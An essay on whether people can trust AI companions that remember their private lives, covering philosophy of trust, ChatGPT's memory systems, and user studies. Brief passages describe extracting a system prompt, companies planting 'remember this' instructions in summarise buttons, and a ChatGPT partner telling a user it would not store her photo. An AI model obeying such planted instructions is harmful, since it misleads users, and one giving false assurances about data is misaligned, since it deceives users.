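# Trusting an AI companion that knows your private life

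## What it means to trust a party that knows more than you

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person returns to for company, support or personal advice. The term covers both apps sold for this purpose and general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use in the same way. People tell these systems about their health, families, money and the worst periods of their lives. The software stores some of what they say, infers more from it, and uses both in later conversations. After a few months, its replies can draw on more of a person's history than most of their friends could recall.

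Whether to trust such a system is a question for moral philosophy as well as for technology and law, because people have always had to depend on parents, doctors and institutions that knew more than they did. Philosophers took up the subject of trust surprisingly late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier still complained of a "strange silence" about it in her tradition.

Suppose a woman waiting for a biopsy result cannot sleep and writes to her AI companion. It reminds her that she also sat up all night the winter she was eight, when her father was in hospital, and that she got through it. She told the companion that story in the spring, during a conversation about something else, and has since forgotten doing so. The message comforts her but also startles her a little.

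Should the system still have this story? If so, should it bring the story up tonight? And does she have any reason to think the message is meant to comfort her, rather than to keep her coming back for the company's sake? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A nurse might have good reason to read about the father in a file and still be wrong to mention him at the bedside. A friend who mentions him tactfully may be doing so because she is about to ask for a loan.

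### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform in a certain way. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because their plans never depended on his caring about them. Baier reserves the word "trust" for reliance on another person's good will, and offers a first definition of it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People often both rely on and trust the same person. A customer relies on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and may also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

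On this account, trust also has a scope. One person trusts another with a particular thing and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. In Baier's other example, someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep the confidence, but usually does not want the friend to remove the source of the trouble. She has told the friend about her affairs but still wants to manage them herself. By that standard, a companion that recalls the hospital winter to comfort its user probably stays within what she entrusted to it, but one that uses the same story to talk her out of visiting her father does not.

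Discretion allows a surgeon or a plumber who acts carelessly, or against a client's interests, to pass the result off as an honest misjudgement. They can then keep the client's trust and the opportunity to do more harm. Baier thought this exposure to disguised ill will was the special risk of trusting, and that nobody could have the benefits of trust without it.

Her appeal to good will has drawn steady criticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out. Onora O'Neill and others object that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them. Relying on good will may also not be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Karen Jones first repaired the account by adding that the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later dropped good will altogether,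 arguing that a definition broad enough to survive the objections would cover almost any positive motive. On Jones's later account, a trustworthy person is responsive to another's dependence, treating it as a reason to act. That person may ultimately act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but not from indifference or ill will.

Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by commitment. To trust someone to do a thing, for Hawley, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reproduces her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on him, but she has no complaint if he stops. If they enjoy eating together, and he describes tomorrow's menu and she says how much she looks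 forward to it, he has something like a commitment, and she can fairly expect an apology if he brings nothing for her. The commitment may be implicit. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* points out that a best friend who fails to turn up in a crisis betrays the friendship, even if they never promised to come. That matters for a product whose maker advertises it as a friend, though the Stanford entry notes as a weakness that the vaguer the commitment, the harder it is to predict from it what the other party will do.

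These accounts disagree about motive but roughly agree that trust is reliance with an added expectation that the other party will respond properly to one's dependence, so that a failure counts as being let down. Researchers who study how people use AI advice often define the terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes their usage, in which trust is a user's attitude to a system and reliance is what the user does with its advice in each case. A person can have little trust in a system and still have no choice but to rely on it.

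### Whether anyone can trust a machine

There is a strong case that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, and it begins with Baier's distinction. If trust is dependence on good will, it needs a party that has a will. Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only "agents, natural or artificial", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things with wills. The political theorist Russell Hardin went further. He said, in a remark quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton" even if its program was to discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily. A very good AI companion would fit that description. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that if trust between people requires the right kind of motive, AI systems do not look like appropriate objects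 of it.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises Mark Ryan's argument that the "rational account" of trust, which treats trust as a good bet on past performance, describes only reliance. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports his point. An employer treats the women on his staff well for years because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. Despite his good record, the women would say he is not trustworthy if they knew his reason. Similarly, a company that wants to keep its subscribers may treat them kindly almost all the time, but this doesn't show whose interests the company will put first when its own conflict with theirs.

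This dispute is about more than vocabulary. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the charge that trust in artefacts is a "category mistake", and adds that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see AI as more human than it is. Someone who believes her AI companion cares about her has less reason to ask who runs it.

Against this view, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that "reliance" is the wrong word for how people relate to AI systems, because people attribute intentions to these systems and therefore feel betrayed by them. This seems right as psychology, but it is a weak reply to Hardin, since people also feel betrayed by their cars, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves hold that an automated system has no real intent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" more broadly than the philosophers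 do, while granting that their objection raises ethical points worth keeping. Some philosophers also allow a broader sense. Paul Faulkner, for example, distinguishes "predictive" trust, which failure can only disappoint, from "affective" trust, which it can betray. On his terms, everyone can accept that people can trust a machine predictively, and the dispute is about whether they can trust it affectively.

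A better reply is that the trust is in the people who made the machine. Baier explicitly allowed trust in firms. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a developer's intent is reflected in what the model can do, and that when trust in an AI rests on trust in its developer, it is trust between people by proxy. This fits companions well because a company decided what the software keeps, what its training rewarded and who else receives the data, and the company can change all of these.

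Hawley herself doubted that one can trust a group. Trust involves a readiness to feel betrayed, and she thought that when people seem to feel betrayed by an organisation, the feeling properly belongs to individuals inside it or to wider social structures. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes much of this. BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed eleven workers, but whether incompetence or corner-cutting explains it, it was hardly a personal slight to the people who are angry about it. Still, he thinks people can trust a group without being prone to such feelings. Trust does take more than reliance, since a corrupt politician may rely on the failings of the courts to stay out of prison, and it would be odd to say that he trusts them. For Bennett, to trust an organisation is to rely on it because one thinks well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them.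 If he is right, the woman can trust her provider, in the full sense, to do whatever it undertook to do with stories like hers.

The remaining suggestion is that trust could rest on the system's own stable dispositions, whoever made it. Hawley's account gives this some support, since she held that acting in line with a commitment is enough for trustworthiness, whatever the motive. If motives don't matter, a machine's lack of them is a weaker objection to trusting it. A model that never used a confidence against the person who shared it, across thousands of conversations and under pressure to do so, would do better than many human confidants.

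A disposition is not yet a commitment, as the colleague with the leftovers shows, and for now only the company behind a companion can make commitments about it. The companion's dispositions also may not last. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who says that each upgrade to his word processor makes his trust in many of its functions tentative again. A provider can replace the model behind a companion overnight, whereas a friend's character seldom changes that fast. Stable dispositions therefore support confident reliance on a particular version of a system, but trust in the fuller sense, if the woman has grounds for any, goes to the provider.

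### When trust is warranted

Trust can be reasonable and still mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a party that is in fact trustworthy. People sometimes trust a skilled liar despite being careful, or an honest adviser without having checked. Someone deciding whether to confide in an AI companion wants good evidence that it is trustworthy, and wants that evidence to exist because the companion is trustworthy.

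Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in a "contract", meaning a particular behaviour that the user expects, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts the risk that it will fail. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, they imagine someone secretly making the model better or worse at keeping the contract while leaving everything else alone. The person's trust is warranted if it would change as a result; otherwise, it has some other cause.

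A user might trust an AI's predictions because its interface looks professional. Well-funded teams tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so a professional-looking interface is some evidence of a good model. But she would go on trusting the predictions if they got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails her.

The same applies to the companion's message about the winter she had described. The woman might expect her companion to recall accurately what she told it, keep her story private, and give advice that serves her. Tonight's message is evidence for the first but hardly for the others, because she could have received the same message if the company sold summaries of her conversations, or if its designers had found that people who hear their childhood memories renew their subscriptions. The message therefore gives her no good reason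 to trust the company's discretion or motives more, even if the company is scrupulous. Between friends, it is often fair to take remembering as a sign of caring, since people tend to remember what matters to them, but software can retrieve a stored note without anything mattering to it.

Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of evidence for trusting a model. A user may understand how the model reaches its answers and find the reasoning sound, or the model may have done well in past use or in tests that resemble the situations in which she will depend on it. Experts can examine the model for her, but then she has to decide which experts to trust. The paper's causal definition of trust applies to the model, but Jacovi and colleagues consider it ill-defined for trust in developers, because with people and organisations it is hard to separate capability from intention and bad luck.

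Trust in the provider has to be judged by an older standard. Baier held that trusting is rational when one has no reason to suspect that the other party has strong motives that conflict with what the trust requires, or when one is confident that other motives would outweigh them. A provider that earns more the longer its users talk has at least one such conflicting motive, so a user would need to find out whether other motives outweigh it.

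### Three ways of knowing more

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not. With an AI companion, the term covers three different situations, and people often confuse worries about one with worries about another.

The most obvious thing an AI companion may know more about than its user is the information it holds about them. Part of this is memory, which *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean pieces of a user's earlier input that a system extracts and supplies again to personalise a later answer. A chat almost never changes the underlying language model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the application saves notes and gives the model the relevant ones with each new message. For example, when a user asks where to have dinner, the application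 might retrieve an old note that she is allergic to gluten.

A companion can also infer things the user never said. In Monteiro and colleagues' example, Alice asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She doesn't describe her job, her relations with her manager or her health, but a language model can plausibly infer something about all three from what it has learned about workplaces. These inferences can be wrong and still persist. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy asking for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system then infers that the user no longer has the allergy.

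The difference between a memory and an inference matters because a person can at least recognise a memory as something she once said, but she may never learn that an inference exists. She would recognise the hospital winter as something she had told the companion. The companion could also infer that she is easiest to persuade late at night, when she is frightened, and her screen might show no sign of it.

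Contextual integrity is a better guide than secrecy to whether the system should hold the woman's story, since she told it herself. Under this theory, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. According to Monteiro and colleagues, that judgement depends on the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle that governs passing it on. Baier's writing on trust contains a good example. Postmen in Greek villages used to read her postcards and tell her the news as they delivered them, such as that her relatives had recovered and would soon arrive. In a small village this was friendly, and it made for better service because the postmen knew where to deliver her mail when she moved. If one of them had told her landlord the same news, it would have been a breach. Carrying the woman's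 story from a spring conversation into tonight's largely fits the norms under which she shared it. Bringing it up while she drafts a job application with a colleague beside her, or passing it to an advertiser, would not.

A companion may also know more than its user about the world, for example about biopsies or tenancy law. Patients and clients are ordinarily in this position. Baier defers to her plumber and sees nothing wrong with it. Economists have formal models of how much a listener can rely on a better-informed adviser whose interests differ from the listener's, but the listener can often get a second opinion.

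A companion's user cannot easily check how the system works or what it aims to do, because only the system or its provider has that information. If a reply mentions her father, it may be because a search through stored notes ranked a story about him as relevant, because training rewarded warmth, or because someone tuned the product to bring users back. If she asks the companion which it was, the answer comes from the system she is trying to check. Bennett describes three ways for a town to find out whether a factory pollutes its river: accept the company's public statements, read the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the water. On her own, a companion's user mostly has only the first option, relying on the provider's statements.

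The user can trust a companion without knowing everything about it. In an article written after *Trust and Antitrust*, and quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier remarked that only those with limited knowledge of another party can trust it, so an omniscient and omnipotent God could not. Past some point, watching the other party replaces trusting it. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier proposed a more usable test: a trust relationship is morally sound to the extent that it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. Love, concern for a shared good and professional pride generally survive such exposure, while fear, ignorance and gullibility generally do not. She allowed exceptions, such as intelligence officers, who may properly rely on the public not knowing what they know.

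The woman would receive the same message about the winter when she was eight whether the provider was relying on the companion's usefulness or on her vulnerability. If the provider counts on remembered details making its answers more useful, it could tell her so, and she would probably go on using the companion. If it counts on her loneliness at two in the morning, or on her assuming that whatever remembers her must care about her, telling her would tend to weaken the influence. Influence that works through concealment or weakness is at least close to manipulation.

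## What ChatGPT stores about its users, and who decides

In the spring of 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog named Cleo and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The picture it returned had a large blue sign in the background, which he had not asked for, that read "Half Moon Bay", the California town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

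Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, connected the sign with an upgrade OpenAI had announced that April, which let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Using a prompt someone else had shared, he got ChatGPT to print the summary it kept of him. The summary included his town, his fondness for pelicans, his experiments with prickly pear syrup and his habit of double-checking figures. It also rated 30 of his recent messages as good "interaction quality" and nine as bad.

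The sign did no harm, and Willison admitted that the sensibly edited summary comforted him a little, but he objected to his lack of control over it. ChatGPT's older memory feature kept a list of notes that he could read and delete, whereas he couldn't tell when the new summary was affecting his results. He had recently tested whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and he had to start again when he realised that it could get his town from earlier chats. Most people never run such tests, so they have little chance of noticing when the summary affects their results.

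### How a remark reaches a later conversation

Since 2024, OpenAI has built three systems that give the model information from a user's past, and each new one requires less work from the user.

OpenAI launched saved memories for ChatGPT in April 2024. While composing a reply, the model can call an internal tool named "bio", which saves a short note about the user. The application then adds the notes to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's message. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how its reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered the dislike ever since.

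In April 2025, OpenAI added the summary that Willison came across. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined it by asking ChatGPT to print its system prompt, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. Below the saved notes, he found assumed preferences about how to answer him, highlights of past topics, a list of "insights" such as his name and profession, and a log of roughly his last 40 conversations, which contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The assumed preferences and highlights were all labeled "high" confidence. When he asked about one-off conversations from a year earlier, ChatGPT had no trace of them, which suggests that it worked from a summary and did not search the transcripts.

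Rehberger's evidence is text that a model produced about its own instructions, and models sometimes invent such text. He checked it on two user accounts. Willison's output had some of the same headings, but his prompt had asked for them by name, so it supports Rehberger's evidence less than it seems to.

In June 2026, OpenAI began moving users to a system in which a background process reads across many conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that notes in the old system went out of date. In its example, a user back home in California asks for take-out and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. The new system updates a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went there in July 2026. Besides chats, ChatGPT's memory can now draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and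 region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

If the woman waiting for her biopsy result used ChatGPT, the model might have saved her story about her father as a note in the spring, or the background process might have worked it into a broader summary weeks later. Either way, the model that comforted her would have received a sentence or two about a hospital along with her message.

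OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. It measures the first aim by asking the model questions that require some fact about the user and rewarding it for using the fact correctly. An instruction not to mention someone called Stan again counts as a preference. None of the three aims covers whether the user would have wanted a detail kept.

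ChatGPT now writes and revises its profile of the user in the background, so a mistaken inference can affect every later answer without the user noticing, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out.

### What the saved notes contain

Researchers can study the saved notes because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this right. Its 80 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, requested their ChatGPT data and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all were from Europe or the United States. The team searched the files for records left by the bio tool and traced each one to the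 message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants.

Of these notes, 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% of the notes in these accounts without a detected request. OpenAI's history of the feature, by contrast, describes saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip.

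Dash and colleagues detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". This method would miss a request like "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of requests is probably somewhat above 4%. It would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saves most notes without being asked. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a language model to label a larger collection, 12,112 notes from 766 users, and found signs of a request in 0.6% of them. He calls this a first pass that still needs manual checking.

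Users may still welcome a note they didn't request. Someone who tells an assistant that she is vegetarian presumably hopes not to have to repeat it. The 96% figure describes who started the notes, but not how many users would have objected to them.

About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, a broad class that includes names. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, overstates the finding by describing all of this data as sensitive. The GDPR has a narrower list of special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and 7% of the notes contained data in those categories. Health was the most common, and about a third of participants had at least one note about their health. One note, in Italian, recorded that the user has rheumatoid arthritis.

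Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of the notes, meaning references to what the user wants, feels, believes or intends. Some of these notes were intimate, such as one about a user who sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another about a fear of failure over career decisions. But 73% of the psychological notes concerned desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, so many of them are mundane. The notes recorded lasting aims far more often than passing moods. Dash and colleagues suggest this is because an assistant meant for long-term use needs information about what a person is trying to do, whereas an advertiser needs only a broad interest category.

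On average, 84% of the words in a note appeared somewhere in the user's whole history, which included earlier notes. The overlap fell to 47% when the team compared each note with only the message that triggered it. The paper's headline claim is that 84% of the notes are grounded in what users said, but the 84% overlap is weak evidence of accuracy because a long enough history will contain most common words.

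A further test gave a better measure by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Users who open the list of saved notes will therefore find both things they said and things ChatGPT inferred, written in the same confident style.

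GPT-4o also assigned the labels for personal and psychological content. On a sample of 100 English notes, its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. For psychological content, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. The 28% is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from a small group of regular users. The study also covers only the saved notes, not the summary that Willison found.

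### Sensitive details and OpenAI's policy

When Dash and colleagues checked OpenAI's documentation in January 2026, it stated that the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively unless the user explicitly asked. Their figures are hard to reconcile with that. About 144 of the 2,050 notes (7 per cent) were sensitive, but the team detected only 84 requests to remember anything. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, about 60 sensitive notes would remain that nobody had asked for.

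The labels come from a model that disagrees with people about a quarter of the time, so part of the 7% figure could be a mistake. Individual notes are harder to dismiss as errors. Garimella found one that listed six medicines, most with their doses, and another containing a database username and password that a student had typed in while getting help with homework. Cases like these are rare, and about two thirds of the notes in his collection held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. But someone who types in a list of medicines usually wants help with them that day, and may not expect ChatGPT to use the list in other conversations.

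Garimella also counted 703 notes with identifying details about other people, such as children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such note. The people described could not consent to the notes and have no way to find out about them. When the woman wrote about her father's illness, she disclosed his medical history as well as details of her own childhood.

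OpenAI has meanwhile changed its wording. The help page for *Your Year with ChatGPT* still carries the older statement, with health details as an example of what ChatGPT will not remember unless asked. On its main memory page, OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advises people to review their settings or use a temporary chat with personalisation switched off. The newer wording leaves the precaution to users instead of describing something OpenAI has undertaken to do. On Hawley's view, in which trust depends on a commitment, this gives users less to trust the company for.

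There is a case for the change, because a flat ban on remembering health details would fail the people who confide most. Someone who talks to a companion through months of illness would find it useless, and perhaps cruel, if it forgot the illness every night. But the same system has to distinguish that person from someone who asked once about a rash, usually without consulting either of them.

### What users can see and delete

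CJR counted five uses of the phrase "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation about memory. Users can in fact turn memory off, correct the summary of what ChatGPT remembers, delete individual notes, and confine memory to a single project. OpenAI added the project option in August 2025, after Willison had asked for something like it. A "Sources" list under a reply can show which past chat, note or email contributed to it.

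The same help page describes the limits. The summary is high-level and may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources may not include every factor either. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT raise a subject less often but deletes nothing. Deleting a chat doesn't delete any separate note made from it, so someone who wants to remove a story has to delete it from the chat, the note and everywhere else it appears. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

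Some users preferred the old list for this reason. One wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and that the explicit list was a big part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured the gap between what assistants keep and what they display. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each, from blood type to immigration status, and opened free accounts for them on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and two other services. The invented users mentioned the facts in passing during ordinary tasks such as drafting emails, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat histories and looked for what remained by reading the memory page, asking the assistant what it remembered,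 and asking about each fact by name.

| Share of the 83 facts, June–July 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed on the memory page | 40% | none | 25% |
| Listed when asked what it remembers | 31% | 17% | 6% |
| Disclosed when asked about each fact | 71% | 30% | 25% |
| Found by any of these methods | 81% | 34% | 31% |

ChatGPT kept far more than Claude or Gemini, and its memory page left out much of it. Claude kept the least, and its memory page showed as many facts as direct questions revealed. It did, however, keep every financial detail. Gemini kept about as much as Claude but displayed none of it. These products change quickly and the audit used only two invented people, so the ranking may not hold. But the table shows that asking the assistant what it remembers, the obvious way to check, gave the least complete answer in two of the three cases.

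Jarin and colleagues tested deletion by removing everything they could, waiting 48 hours and asking again about each fact. Gemini disclosed nothing, and Claude got under 1% of the answers right. ChatGPT still answered correctly 27% of the time, including about a bowel disease. The researchers had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. Delay may explain part of ChatGPT's result, because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems and allows itself 30 days for some kinds of memory.

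Outsiders, as well as users and AI companies, can influence what an assistant keeps. When tested with invented users, Claude stored none of their names, phone numbers or email addresses from ordinary chats, but it kept half of such identifiers when they appeared in pasted text containing phrases like "remember this". CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to exploit the same weakness by embedding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

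Memories can also move between companies. In March 2026, Google launched a tool that imports what another assistant has stored about a person into Gemini. Gaertner (2026) notes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that the pasted text in Google's demonstration includes a description of itself as "a durable synthesis" of someone's memories. The tool could also import any mistaken inferences in the old assistant's notes.

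### How users picture the memory

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about how its memory compares with a person's. Participants thought that ChatGPT never forgets, and that its memory is detailed, accurate and free of emotion. But ChatGPT does forget, since OpenAI says that memory does not retain every detail, and Rehberger's year-old conversations had left no trace. Its memory is also only partly accurate, given the outdated entries and the guesses about musical taste. Users who believe the record is complete and correct have little reason to check it.

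The participants also thought that ChatGPT's memory, like a person's, helps to build a relationship, although they saw no feeling behind it. Companies have encouraged this view, and Gaertner traces how their sales pitch grew. In 2024, OpenAI made the modest claim that memory saves people from repeating information. By April 2025, the head of Microsoft AI was writing that its Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are".

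Most of the people interviewed were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them, and they wanted to see and control more of it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, but surprise is to be expected when the system writes nearly all of the notes without being asked. The interviewees were at least taking part in a study about memory, whereas the woman waiting for her biopsy result learned only from a reply that her companion had kept her story.

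## How people react when an AI brings up their past

When an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. About ten years earlier, Facebook had shown the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" video with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. Unlike the ring, those pictures were accurate, so a system with a better memory would have shown him the same ones.

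An AI companion can likewise be wrong to mention something it remembers correctly. The companion's message startled the woman waiting for her biopsy result, though she did not dispute its accuracy. Research on what makes these messages welcome is recent and consists mostly of interviews with small groups of users, whose answers at first seem to conflict.

### Showing people what a model can infer

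Users ordinarily never see the conclusions a language model can draw from their chats. To study how people react to these conclusions, Monteiro and colleagues built a web tool, the Reflective Layer, that processes a person's exported ChatGPT history in stages. One model extracts "observations", which are facts the user stated, from the user's messages. A stronger model combines observations, often from different conversations, into inferences. It gives each inference a confidence score and estimates how sensitive it is.

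In one example, Alice asks for help with a sick-leave email. The tool records from her messages that she is writing to her manager, woke up with a fever again, and can still hand over some client work tonight. It then infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. It also infers a possible ongoing health problem. Alice stated neither, but she can click on each inference to see the messages it was based on.

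The tool read at most 100 recent conversations per person and four messages from each, but it produced an average of 411 inferences per participant. The 18 participants were American, and most used chatbots every day. They browsed the results for about 15 minutes and then rated 12 inferences each. They had picked six of these because they stood out, and the other six were the most sensitive of the rest. One person had only 11 to rate, so there were 215 ratings in all.

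The participants reacted calmly, although this selection leaned towards sensitive material. On average, they rated their comfort with the system having made an inference at 4.0 on a five-point scale. When asked afterwards how they felt, they rated "interested" at 4.3 on average, and "upset" and "afraid" at about 1.7 each. One participant said the tool had revealed patterns that rereading the chats had not, "almost like a journal".

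Some people reacted more sharply than the averages show. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The tool used one woman's messages about caregiving and coursework to describe how she had persevered under strain. Reading the description brought the struggle back and made her realise how much she had told OpenAI.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. They rated their comfort with these 23 inferences at 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the 12 they found intrusive but had expected. When the tool suggested to one participant that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not expected a system to infer this from those conversations, though she did not dispute it or regret anything she had typed.

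Monteiro and colleagues trace the discomfort to two sources, one of which is misrepresentation. The tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in as a fact about that participant, attached the wrong name to another, and treated a third person's single request as a habit. Errors like these bothered people far more reliably than exposure did. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated inaccurate, but with only 15 of the 166 they rated accurate.

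The other source is information being used in ways the person did not expect when typing it. Participants judged that 23 of the accurate inferences were not worth the system knowing. Twelve people objected to information from one part of their life turning up in another. One of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Similarly, some of the 20 ChatGPT users in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) valued memory within a software project but disliked personal details following them into unrelated conversations. Purpose also mattered, because people type a great deal into a chatbot to get a task done, without meaning to describe themselves. One participant in the Reflective Layer study had once brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred that the participant was interested in acting.

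People's comfort with an inference depended most on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 when OpenAI or a similar provider would use it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when third-party tools would act on it, for example by drafting an email for the user. For every kind of recipient, people were least comfortable with inferences about relationships. Participants said they were more comfortable with the provider because they had chosen to deal with it and got something in return. The ratings fit this explanation, since people were more comfortable with the provider using an inference when it seemed more useful, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers.

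Each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the scores cannot show whether people object to advertisers receiving an inference or to its use for advertising. The distinction matters because, as Monteiro and colleagues point out, OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with ChatGPT. Someone who is happy for the provider to have an inference but unhappy for advertisers to benefit from it may find that both happen at once.

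ChatGPT had not necessarily made these inferences either. They show what a model could infer from a user's history, and the people reading them had volunteered to find out, so their curiosity is to be expected. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that people were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT had actually remembered.

### Being remembered by a romantic partner

People in romantic relationships with AI seem to draw a stricter line. Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), mostly from China and the United States, who had used 14 platforms between them. Many liked a partner that remembered their hobbies and preferences. They accepted a partner recalling what they had willingly told it, but called it invasive for a partner to research or infer new facts by itself. One man imagined his partner looking him up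 online unprompted and saying, "Oh, so you live here, right?" Another thought it would be frightening if his partner suddenly used his real name.

Part of the reason these people recoiled from inference, when the ChatGPT users mostly found it interesting, is that the two groups had different things in mind. The Reflective Layer drew only on what participants had typed, whereas the man who worried about his address was imagining a web search, something that had not happened to him. Only six of the 17 raised this kind of concern, and the examples Ma and colleagues quote are about a search and a recalled name. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people dislike a partner that investigates them, but weaker evidence that they object to inference itself.

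Anonymity explains more of these reactions. Nine of the 17 took care to hide their own or other people's identities, many of them through role-play. The man who feared hearing his real name had given his AI partner a partly invented description of himself. Hearing the name would connect two lives he had kept apart, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT to write work emails wouldn't mind seeing her name at the bottom of one.

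The setting also differed. Participants in the Reflective Layer study were there to inspect a system, and they could click on each claim to see the evidence for it. When a partner makes a remark in the middle of a conversation, the person has to respond without knowing where the remark came from.

All 17 romantic users said they shared more as the relationship deepened, and one said she would choose her partner over privacy "every single day". In the interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion apps tended to trust the companion but had doubts about the company. They said they were more careful with ChatGPT, which one called "the very intelligent box that I put information into". Several worried less about a platform holding too much of their data than about it losing the data, and their companion's memories with it.

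A woman in Ma and colleagues' study hesitated to send a photograph of herself to her AI partner, which ran on ChatGPT. It told her not to worry because it would not store the picture, and she sent it. But OpenAI decides what happens to uploaded photographs, so the model could not guarantee that.

Both groups reacted badly when a system knew something they had not expected it to know. The imagined remark about the address is intrusive and surprising, as were the inferences that the ChatGPT users liked least.

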